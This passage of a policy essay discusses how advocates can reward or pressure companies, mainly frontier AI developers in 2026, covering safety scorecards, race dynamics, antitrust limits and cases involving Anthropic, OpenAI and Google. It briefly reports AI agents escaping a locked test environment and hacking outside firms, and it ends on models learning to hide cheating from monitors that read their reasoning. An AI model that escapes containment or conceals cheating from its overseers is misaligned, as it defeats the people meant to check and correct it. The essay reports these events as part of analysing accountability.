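If Duchin was right, a moderate group that praises one good decision may give the company a respectable ally and take one away from its harsher critics. Consistent with this worry, Simpson and Grandy (2024) report in *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* that when hydropower companies dealt early with the concerns of regulators and moderate groups, the wider movement became less able to delay their licenses. A company might achieve that by fixing real problems, which is what moderates want, but the result is harmful when minor concessions are enough to satisfy them.

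For example, suppose a company expects a united campaign to do 40 in damage. If a moderate group settles for reforms that cost 20, the remaining groups can do only 10 in damage, so the company loses 30 in total instead of 40. But if all the groups have said publicly that they will accept nothing less than reforms costing 35, and that they will all stop if they get them, the company does better to pay the 35 than to suffer the 40. The movement then gets nearly twice as much reform as the moderate group would have accepted alone.

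Open coordination of this kind counters much of Duchin's strategy, because a company gains little by approaching the moderates first if it knows they won't settle for less. It also lets supporters see whether a moderate group has lowered its standard. Paper campaigners have tried this. The Environmental Paper Network coalition published milestones for judging pulp companies, and WWF-Indonesia's *Advisory to Buyers and Investors of Royal Golden Eagle* urged APRIL to meet similar ones.

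A coalition that lets its strictest member set the shared demand may get nothing. If meeting the demand would cost the company 45, it will refuse and take the 40 in damage. A member may also settle early despite agreeing to coordinate. Grandy and Hiatt warn that coordination between moderates and radicals is risky because one side often gains at the other's expense. Legislators can also dismiss moderates more easily if the moderates appear to have planned the radicals' protests. Groups can reduce that danger by publicly agreeing on what a company must do while each remains responsible for its own tactics.

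Some groups disagree too deeply to share any demand. A group that wants the oil company to close can't honestly promise to stop campaigning in return for methane repairs. It could still promise to stop criticizing the leaks once they are fixed, which would give the company a reason to make the repairs.

### One group or two

A single group can both praise a company and campaign against it. PETA worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 and launched a campaign called McCruelty over how the company's suppliers slaughtered chickens. A group like this can promise to stop a campaign because it controls it. Its praise also carries more weight if people know it is willing to attack.

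The drawback is that the people who negotiated an agreement also have to decide whether it has failed. Greenpeace took five years to stop working with APP, and journalists found the hidden links first. Companies may also be slower to share information with a group that could use it against them. When the research firm GreenBiz surveyed companies about advocacy groups, it classed the Environmental Defense Fund as a "Trusted Partner" and the Rainforest Action Network as one of "The Uninvited", and placed Greenpeace between them.

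When two groups divide the roles, one can cooperate and keep its access to the company while the other keeps up the threat, and neither has to change its public character. WWF-Indonesia had not negotiated the truce with APP, so it could tell buyers in 2013 that the company had not yet proved itself. But a cooperative group cannot call off another group's campaign, so its approval protects a company less. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* finds no clear advantage for groups such as Greenpeace that both confront and cooperate, but its game did not include such a group for comparison.

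The choice probably depends on how easily outsiders can check the company's conduct. EFF could do both jobs with Apple because anyone could see what Apple had announced. When the facts are hidden, as they were in Indonesia, the case for a separate critic with no agreement to protect is stronger.

In the oil company example, a group with engineers could measure the leaks and credit the repairs while another group opposed the new fields. Both could sign a public page that lists the required leak rate, an independent inspector and the date of the next review. On the same page, they would state what each group will do if the company misses the target, and that both will keep opposing the drilling even if the company meets it.

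## Who can reward a frontier AI developer

Few people outside a frontier AI developer can find out what its unreleased models do or how closely its staff watch them, whereas an inspector with the right instrument can measure a methane leak. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warned that an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".

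These companies differ from oil and paper producers in other ways too. There are too few of them to compare a large group that received praise with one that didn't. They compete on speed, so if a safety measure delays a model by two months, the delay can cost far more than the measure itself. They also depend on a small pool of AI researchers, many of whom fear what they are building.

Some critics also object to the product itself. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. Someone who signed it could credit a developer for better security but couldn't consistently endorse its attempt to build such a system now.

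### Customers and investors

Customers pay most readily for safety that protects them. A business that lets an AI agent edit its files wants one that won't delete them, but it gains little from its supplier's precautions against helping someone build a biological weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to unpopular models and an impressive new model from OpenAI. If that is right, customers probably care more about how well a model works than about praise for a safety decision.

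Anthropic discussed its reputation in the prospectus for its planned stock listing, published on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages covered risks, including the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company said that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

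A reputation for safety can also hurt the company. Anthropic told investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). An advocate who calls Anthropic "the safety company" may please recruits but also give its political opponents something to quote.

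The section containing these warnings is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the length is weak evidence of how much Anthropic worries about the risks, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

Investors can give or withhold money, but they can't easily use it to reward one decision. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus shows that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anyone who buys newly issued shares because they like the company's safety testing also helps pay for that plan. Investors will have few votes, because a special class of share lets the founders largely keep control. The company also had $131 billion on hand, although it had committed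 to spending about $800 billion on computing. Investors may have more influence when it next needs to raise money, if enough of them ask for the same thing.

### Employees

A frontier AI developer can replace a lost subscriber more easily than it can replace a leading researcher. On July 28, 2026, employees of several developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

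The letter was addressed to the government, so it put little direct pressure on the signers' employers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a supportive statement from OpenAI. The company said it believed AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Signing therefore probably carried little risk for OpenAI's staff. But officials may still take the letter seriously, because they don't expect people who build a technology to ask for a way to slow it.

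On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He acknowledged that staff have far more information and resources than the public, which is a real reason to stay. He also has an interest in their leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that takes a different approach to building AI, and told readers that it lacked "people like you".

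Bengio's call applies to every frontier company, so it is a poor way to influence any particular decision. A company that improves its safety testing loses the same researchers as one that abandons it. The call makes more sense for someone who wants to weaken the companies or strengthen the alternatives than for someone who wants to reform the companies.

The people who answer it will also tend to be those who care most about safety, so the companies may have fewer staff who would object to a reckless release. Benton describes former colleagues who worried that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Benton left anyway and was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Experience from inside an AI company could help outsiders there check the companies.

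Staff who want to change a decision could instead say publicly what would make them leave. For example, 50 researchers could announce that they will resign if the company releases its next model without an outside safety test. The company could then keep them by arranging the test. Researchers who make such a threat risk being fired, so advocates could offer them legal help or another job.

### Officials

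Government officials can help or harm a company more than any advocate can. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow certain military uses. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, Nolan reports.

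When officials penalize a company heavily for a decision, praise won't make up for the loss. Advocates who approve of the decision may help more by asking officials to lift the penalty, and they can do so without taking a position on the company's models.

Officials can also stop a product. In June, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If officials use a company's safety record to decide which models to allow, credit for that record could help the company release a more powerful model.

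### Rivals

A rival can reward a company's restraint by matching it or punish it by taking its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does. To reverse this, a reward for slowing down would have to be worth more than 3, the amount a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. If racing alone were worth 20, the reward would have to exceed 17. Praise may persuade a company to publish a test result, but it probably won't persuade one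 to give up a lead worth billions.

If an enforceable agreement has each company slow down only when an inspector confirms that the other has, neither can race alone, and both prefer slowing down together (a payoff of 3 each) to racing each other (1 each). Several developers say they would accept something like this. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' calls for a pause depend on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, and don't define what would start or end the pause.

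A company's promise to act only if its rivals do too requires little of it until they agree, so the promise deserves little credit by itself. Advocates can give more credit for commitments the company carries out alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

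### How the AI Safety Index works

Outsiders who can't inspect a developer often rely on scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. In 2024 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By 2026 the institute was describing its aim as "creating reputational pressure".

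The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers companies' published plans for identifying and controlling severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
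- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers what companies publish, which voluntary codes they sign and how they approach regulation.

The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

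| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
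| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Small differences can change a letter grade. A C+ requires 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The six areas count equally, so a company could drop a full letter in existential safety, gain one in information sharing and keep the same overall score.

The index grades companies on their practices and, to some extent, their strategies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organized. A developer trying to build superintelligence can hardly endorse it. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey.

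The institute grades against fixed standards, so in principle every company could pass or every company could fail. But readers also use the grades to rank the companies. Anthropic can truthfully say that it came first, while a critic can truthfully cite its D+ for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first "but received only a C+ overall".

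A ranking can exaggerate a company's progress. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, but its grade rose only from D to D+, and the grades of both companies it overtook fell.

A ranking helps a researcher choose between job offers, but a regulator needs an absolute grade to judge whether even the best company is safe enough. A company that is comfortably first in a ranking has little reason to improve, but it still has something to gain if its absolute grade is a C+. However, if every company keeps getting poor grades, managers may conclude that nothing they could realistically do would satisfy the graders.

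The institute also lists what each leading company did well and what it should change, so an advocate can quote specific praise instead of the overall grade. It praised OpenAI's external testing and recommended that the company's leaders no longer be able to override its safety advisers.

### Whether scores changed conduct

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, is narrower. It gives a developer one point for each "yes" on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the developer discloses, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the finished model.

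The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of that rise came from the rating process. The researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is strong evidence that a scorecard can get companies to disclose more.

In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average fell to 40, although the scores aren't fully comparable because the researchers had changed some of the questions and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers were mostly in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to lead. IBM's score also shows how far transparency can differ from safety at the frontier, since its models are much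 less capable than the leading ones and a competitor would learn less from its disclosures.

The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure, but its graders depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap between leaders and stragglers in the December 2025 edition partly to "limited disclosure". A company can therefore get a low grade because it does little about safety or because it publishes little about what it does.

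Some practices have improved since the first edition. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only rated company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. By mid-2026, Anthropic had published one too. But the 2026 reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies.

Other practices got worse after the institute praised them. In July 2025 it credited Anthropic with running the only trials that used human participants to test whether AI increased biological risks, and with not training its models on users' data. The next month Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. In 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models they assessed. Anthropic received the highest grade in both editions, so it stayed in first place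 without these practices.

Companies can also respond to a bad grade by cooperating less. xAI answered the institute's survey in the past but not in 2026, when it received an F.

The index may also have led companies to do useful things they would not otherwise have done. Nobody can tell from the grades alone, because the leading companies also faced new laws in Europe and several American states. Overall, there is good evidence that scorecards have increased disclosure, at least for a while, but very little that they have led companies to make costly changes in conduct.

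Good grades for safety procedures also don't guarantee that the procedures will work. The reviewers rated OpenAI highest for risk assessment, but on July 21, weeks after they finished collecting evidence, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. OpenAI's testing may still have been better than its rivals', but its top rating was a poor guide to whether that testing was good enough.

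### Judging practices or a company's place in the race

AI Lab Watch, a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, rated developers on individual practices for preventing extreme risks. It rated Anthropic and OpenAI the least bad. One critic replied that the ratings missed the larger problem, because both companies get nearly all their income from AI, which gives them strong reasons to race. Google earns most of its money elsewhere, and the value of its employees' shares depends less on AI. Meta was then giving its models away, which might have made it less profitable for others to build them.

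The critic was right that a company's incentives help predict what it will do when safety becomes expensive, but they don't predict it reliably. Two years later, Google DeepMind and Meta still had lower overall scores than Anthropic and OpenAI on the AI Safety Index, though the scores may partly reflect how much each company disclosed.

Ratings of a company's practices are also better at changing its behavior than ratings of its place in the industry. OpenAI can let in more outside testers next month, but it can't make AI a small part of its business. A score based on its place in the industry would give it no reason to add testers.

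Someone deciding where to work or invest needs to know whether a company's existence makes the AI race more dangerous, because their labor or money will support the whole company. A high score for its testing doesn't measure that. An advocate could publish separate judgments of the company's testing and its overall effect, for example by rating its testing as the best in the industry while advising researchers not to work there.

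People who want to work at a frontier AI company may find it easier to criticize its individual practices than its overall strategy, so their silence about the strategy may not mean they agree with it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long defended its place at the frontier with an argument that Amodei calls a "race to the top". The argument is that a leading company gains staff, customers or a better reputation by adopting a good practice, and its rivals then copy the practice to keep up. This removes the leader's advantage and gives it a reason to find another improvement. Amodei has cited the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

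For this to work, people have to reward the leader, and rivals have to copy the leader because of that reward. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By 2026, five of the nine companies on the AI Safety Index had one.

The order fits the theory, but governments were also asking for these documents. Britain requested safety policies from leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following May. Anthropic's example may have influenced what they wrote even if it didn't prompt them to write it. Good ideas also don't always start with the leader. On whistleblowing policies, the company at the top of the index followed the one below it.

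Companies have also abandoned commitments that, according to the theory, they should have kept. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's retreat can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic changed its pledge in 2026, and OpenAI had already allowed itself in April 2025 to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a risky model without similar ones.

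Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Meanwhile, their employers were reportedly negotiating for the military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's refusal had won admirers among its rivals' staff but had also given those rivals a business opportunity.

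These cases suggest that companies copy easy practices, such as publishing a framework, more readily than promises that could make them lose their lead, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. A race to the top could still do some good, because an easy practice may catch a serious problem, but advocates can't rely on such a race to make companies slow down.

Critics also argue that rewarding the leader speeds up the race. To set an example at the frontier, a company has to build some of the most capable models. Praise helps it attract researchers and money, and its rivals may respond by moving faster. The index's reviewers described its two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI.

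Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Praise for the leading developer's new safety measure persuades all of them to adopt it, which cuts that chance to 1.8 percent. If the praise also speeds up the race enough to raise the new risk by a ninth, the chance returns to 2 percent. Praise for one safety measure probably speeds up the race much less than advice to join or invest in the company, so an advocate who praises only the measure can still encourage some imitation while speeding up the race less.

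Defenders of the leading companies might reply that less careful people would continue the race without them. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But the consequences can be worse when those models do go wrong, according to the same article. Bengio rejects the claim that a careful company must build such AI first, because he thinks no company is prepared to do so safely.

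### What companies can legally agree to

If companies won't slow down alone, they could agree to do it together, but American antitrust law may prevent this. The law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually legally delay a model on its own, and a rival can copy that decision without any agreement.

In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, the threat of such suits can discourage companies from discussing a joint pause. Benton had warned earlier that month that companies lacked the legal protection to restrain themselves together.

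Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case is different, for instance because they were only setting a common safety standard, but an agreement to release better models more slowly looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban.

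An advocate can ask each developer to adopt the same safety test and praise those that do. Carrying promises between developers, such as "we will delay our model if you delay yours", is riskier, because courts have sometimes found an illegal agreement between competitors who dealt only through a go-between. Companies have much more freedom to ask the government jointly for a law that limits them all. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" similarly asked the government to help prepare for a slowdown.

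## How advocates judged frontier AI developers in 2026

In 2026 advocates had to judge decisions by frontier AI developers, often within days and with little inside information. The same four tests apply to every company: what the company gave up, whether the decision would have happened anyway, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the company has acted or only promised to. Anthropic drew the most praise and the most blame, partly because it presents safety as its purpose.

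### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

On Tuesday, February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its models without restriction. The company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and on Thursday its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop those two limits (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*).

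Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, a small amount for a company with annual revenue of about $14 billion. The more serious threats came from officials who warned that they might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over its products. President Trump then cut the company off, and the Pentagon later applied the label.

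Anthropic's refusal does well on the four tests. Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and all three were supplying a new internal military network while Anthropic was not, so an indifferent company would probably have agreed. Both sides argued in public, so outsiders could see that the refusal was real.

The practical benefit of Anthropic's two limits on military use is less certain. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either of the prohibited uses, but Anthropic said the contract language it received did almost nothing to prevent them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also stressed how valuable the company's technology was to the armed forces and kept negotiating. Someone who opposes all military AI could therefore credit Anthropic for the two limits and nothing else.

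Much of the public support was just as narrow. Republican senator Thom Tillis said officials should listen when a company resists "a market opportunity for fear of negative consequences." Democratic senator Mark Warner objected to the Pentagon's bullying and called on Congress to pass binding rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that people's privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people, which criticized that dependence as much as it defended Anthropic. The American Civil Liberties Union later supported the company in court on free speech grounds. All four could take these positions without recommending Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or approving of the race to build more capable AI.

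Customers rewarded the company more broadly, and Claude passed ChatGPT in US app downloads that weekend. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. It also estimated that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday.

Those figures reflect more than a reward for Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on Friday, so some people were punishing OpenAI. Others had probably just heard of Claude for the first time. A download is also free, and this kind of support can fade quickly, as the buycott of Goya's beans did within three weeks. Anyone who went on to pay for Claude also helped fund Anthropic's next model.

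Praise can't have caused Anthropic's refusal, because most of it came afterwards, but it may have helped the company hold its position through months of litigation. The signal's clearest effect was on OpenAI. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Departing customers, OpenAI's own staff and civil liberties groups were all pressing for that change at once, so it can't be credited to any one of them.

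### The safety policy Anthropic changed that week

Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum and two days before the refusal. The policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In version 3, Anthropic dropped that commitment and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training while others carried on would not help anyone.

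Kaplan may be right about the effect of Anthropic stopping alone, but the old commitment was valuable because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. The change gave Anthropic more freedom to keep up with its rivals. Outsiders could easily check the change by comparing the old and new versions.

The two military limits did not depend on this policy, so an advocate could praise the refusal and condemn the policy's new version in the same week. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute came close to doing so. In a February 28 TechCrunch interview about the Pentagon dispute, he criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitment and AI companies in general for resisting binding regulation.

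Praise for the refusal did not protect Anthropic from criticism of its new policy for long, if at all. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index attacked the policy in July, and critics were still citing it in October and November. The refusal may have drawn attention away from the policy in the first few days, when the Pentagon story dominated the news. A researcher could test this by comparing how many advocacy groups commented on version 3 with how many commented in April 2025, when OpenAI loosened its own framework but was not also in the news for a popular stand.

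### The leaked bill and two lists of nine

On October 16 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would replace parts of state law with federal rules. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the draft with the Frontier Act, the main safety bill already before Congress. He judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill at all, because it would override so much state law.

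Anthropic replied that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Calvin listed nine reasons for doubting the company. Amodei answered two days later in a post with more than 800,000 views.

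| What Calvin criticized | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team designing the company's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slowdown |
| Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a weaker second framework with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company | Changes the company needed for flexibility |
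| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the leaked bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he took responsibility |

Amodei then listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos models and refused the Pentagon's demands. It supported export controls and did not sell to companies under Chinese control. It published long reports on its models, and Amodei had written an essay on AI policy. The company had also put 5 percent of its stock into a public benefit fund.

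These decisions differ greatly in how much they reveal about a company, and the Mythos delay is among the most revealing. Amodei said that Anthropic had the models in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense until June, when it had better safeguards. He thought this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Outsiders could see when the public got access, but they had to take the company's word for when the models were ready. Publishing an essay and refusing Chinese customers reveal less, because an essay takes little sacrifice and refusing Chinese customers is popular in Washington.

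Anthropic might also have made some of the decisions anyway. Mowshowitz accepted that they involved substantial sacrifices and did not think any were schemes, but believed that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. For example, a company that released a powerful hacking tool without safeguards could expect trouble from customers and officials, whatever it thought about safety.

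Amodei wrote that his list far outweighed Calvin's. Comparing two lists of nine can't settle that, because one decision that speeds up a dangerous technology could do more harm than nine good decisions prevent. But advocates need to weigh the lists against each other only if they want to endorse or condemn the company as a whole. They can credit the Mythos delay and oppose the leaked bill without deciding which matters more. Mowshowitz similarly praised Amodei for replying in detail, while calling Anthropic possibly the best of the alternatives but still "insufficient to meet the moment."

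### When the criticized acts are the strategy

Amodei replied mainly that many of the acts Calvin criticized follow from the "race to the top", a strategy the company has held for years. He argued that this strategy works much better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. A company can't stay there without chips, computing power and fast research.

He has a point, because Calvin's list mixed objections to the strategy with complaints about lapses, and the two call for different remedies. Anthropic withdrew its misleading letter to Congress within a week, but it can't give up its computing deals without losing its place in the AI race. An advocate who presents those deals as a lapse is therefore asking Anthropic to change its strategy, even though the request looks like one for better conduct.

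But showing that an act follows from a strategy justifies the act only if the strategy is right. Someone who thinks the race is too dangerous will count $500 billion of computing power as harm, and learning that Anthropic planned it gives them no reason to change their mind. Amodei's reply moves the argument to whether a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer.

The reply also weakens part of his own case, because the good decisions are also part of the strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he explains that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

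If that is true, Anthropic's good practices are partly an investment, because they attract valuable staff. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 and attracts recruits worth 8. The net cost is only 2, so the safeguard is weaker evidence of the company's motives than the initial cost suggests. If the recruits were worth 12, even a company with no interest in safety would adopt it. The more a practice benefits the company that adopts it, the more reason rivals have to copy it, but the less it reveals about that company. Amodei can fairly claim some credit for acting on good motives and some for giving rivals a reason to follow, but not full credit for both.

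Amodei's request to recruits is still a good example of a selective signal, because a rival learns exactly which practice lost it an employee. The only evidence that it works is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but worries that applicants may praise a safeguard just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the safeguard's importance. Recruits also send the signal by going to work for Anthropic, which helps its whole strategy. People who turn Anthropic down could likewise tell it which decision put them off.

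Calvin's criticism of the bill may have had some effect. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should let states go further in most areas. He also wanted the government to have the power to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Both positions are closer to Calvin's than the October draft was, and they address provisions that Calvin and others had named six weeks earlier.

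Amodei had also fought an attempt to override state AI laws in 2025, so he may have been returning to his own view rather than giving in. Because the change appeared in an essay, not a bill, advocates could acknowledge it in November and save most of the credit until Anthropic publishes or supports legislative text that contains it.

In their October exchange, Amodei admitted mistakes over the letter, the remark and the bill, but he admitted none over chips, computing deals or research speed and defended the company's strategy. Advocates therefore have reason to raise specific, fixable complaints with the company separately from their objection to its strategy. The larger objection is still worth making because it may influence lawmakers, investors and people considering a job there.

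### OpenAI's dismissals

In October, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the value of outside evaluation of its safeguards. On October 9 it also announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job.

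Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, so an advocate who declares either side guilty is guessing. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers. It could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics, and its announcement might read the same in either case.

The dispute still affects how much credit OpenAI should get for welcoming outside evaluators. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, and employees who think they could be fired for speaking frankly will say less. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the remaining staff can't see the evidence either.

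Advocates can therefore credit OpenAI for a past evaluation, but shouldn't assume that future evaluators will learn as much. They could ask the company to publish rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and to let an independent lawyer review the dismissals and report the conclusion. Advocates can make both requests without assuming that OpenAI did anything wrong. Agreeing would do the company little harm if its account is true, and outsiders could easily see whether it had agreed.

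There is no good evidence that the public reaction changed OpenAI's conduct, and the company kept to its explanation. Any later resignations would be hard to trace to the dismissals, because Yoshua Bengio had called on safety-minded staff to leave all the frontier companies the day before.

### Google's candor and Moonshot's restraint

On October 13 Google disclosed a mistake it had made while training a model. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning can reveal cheating. Training a model not to write about cheating could therefore teach it to cheat undetected.

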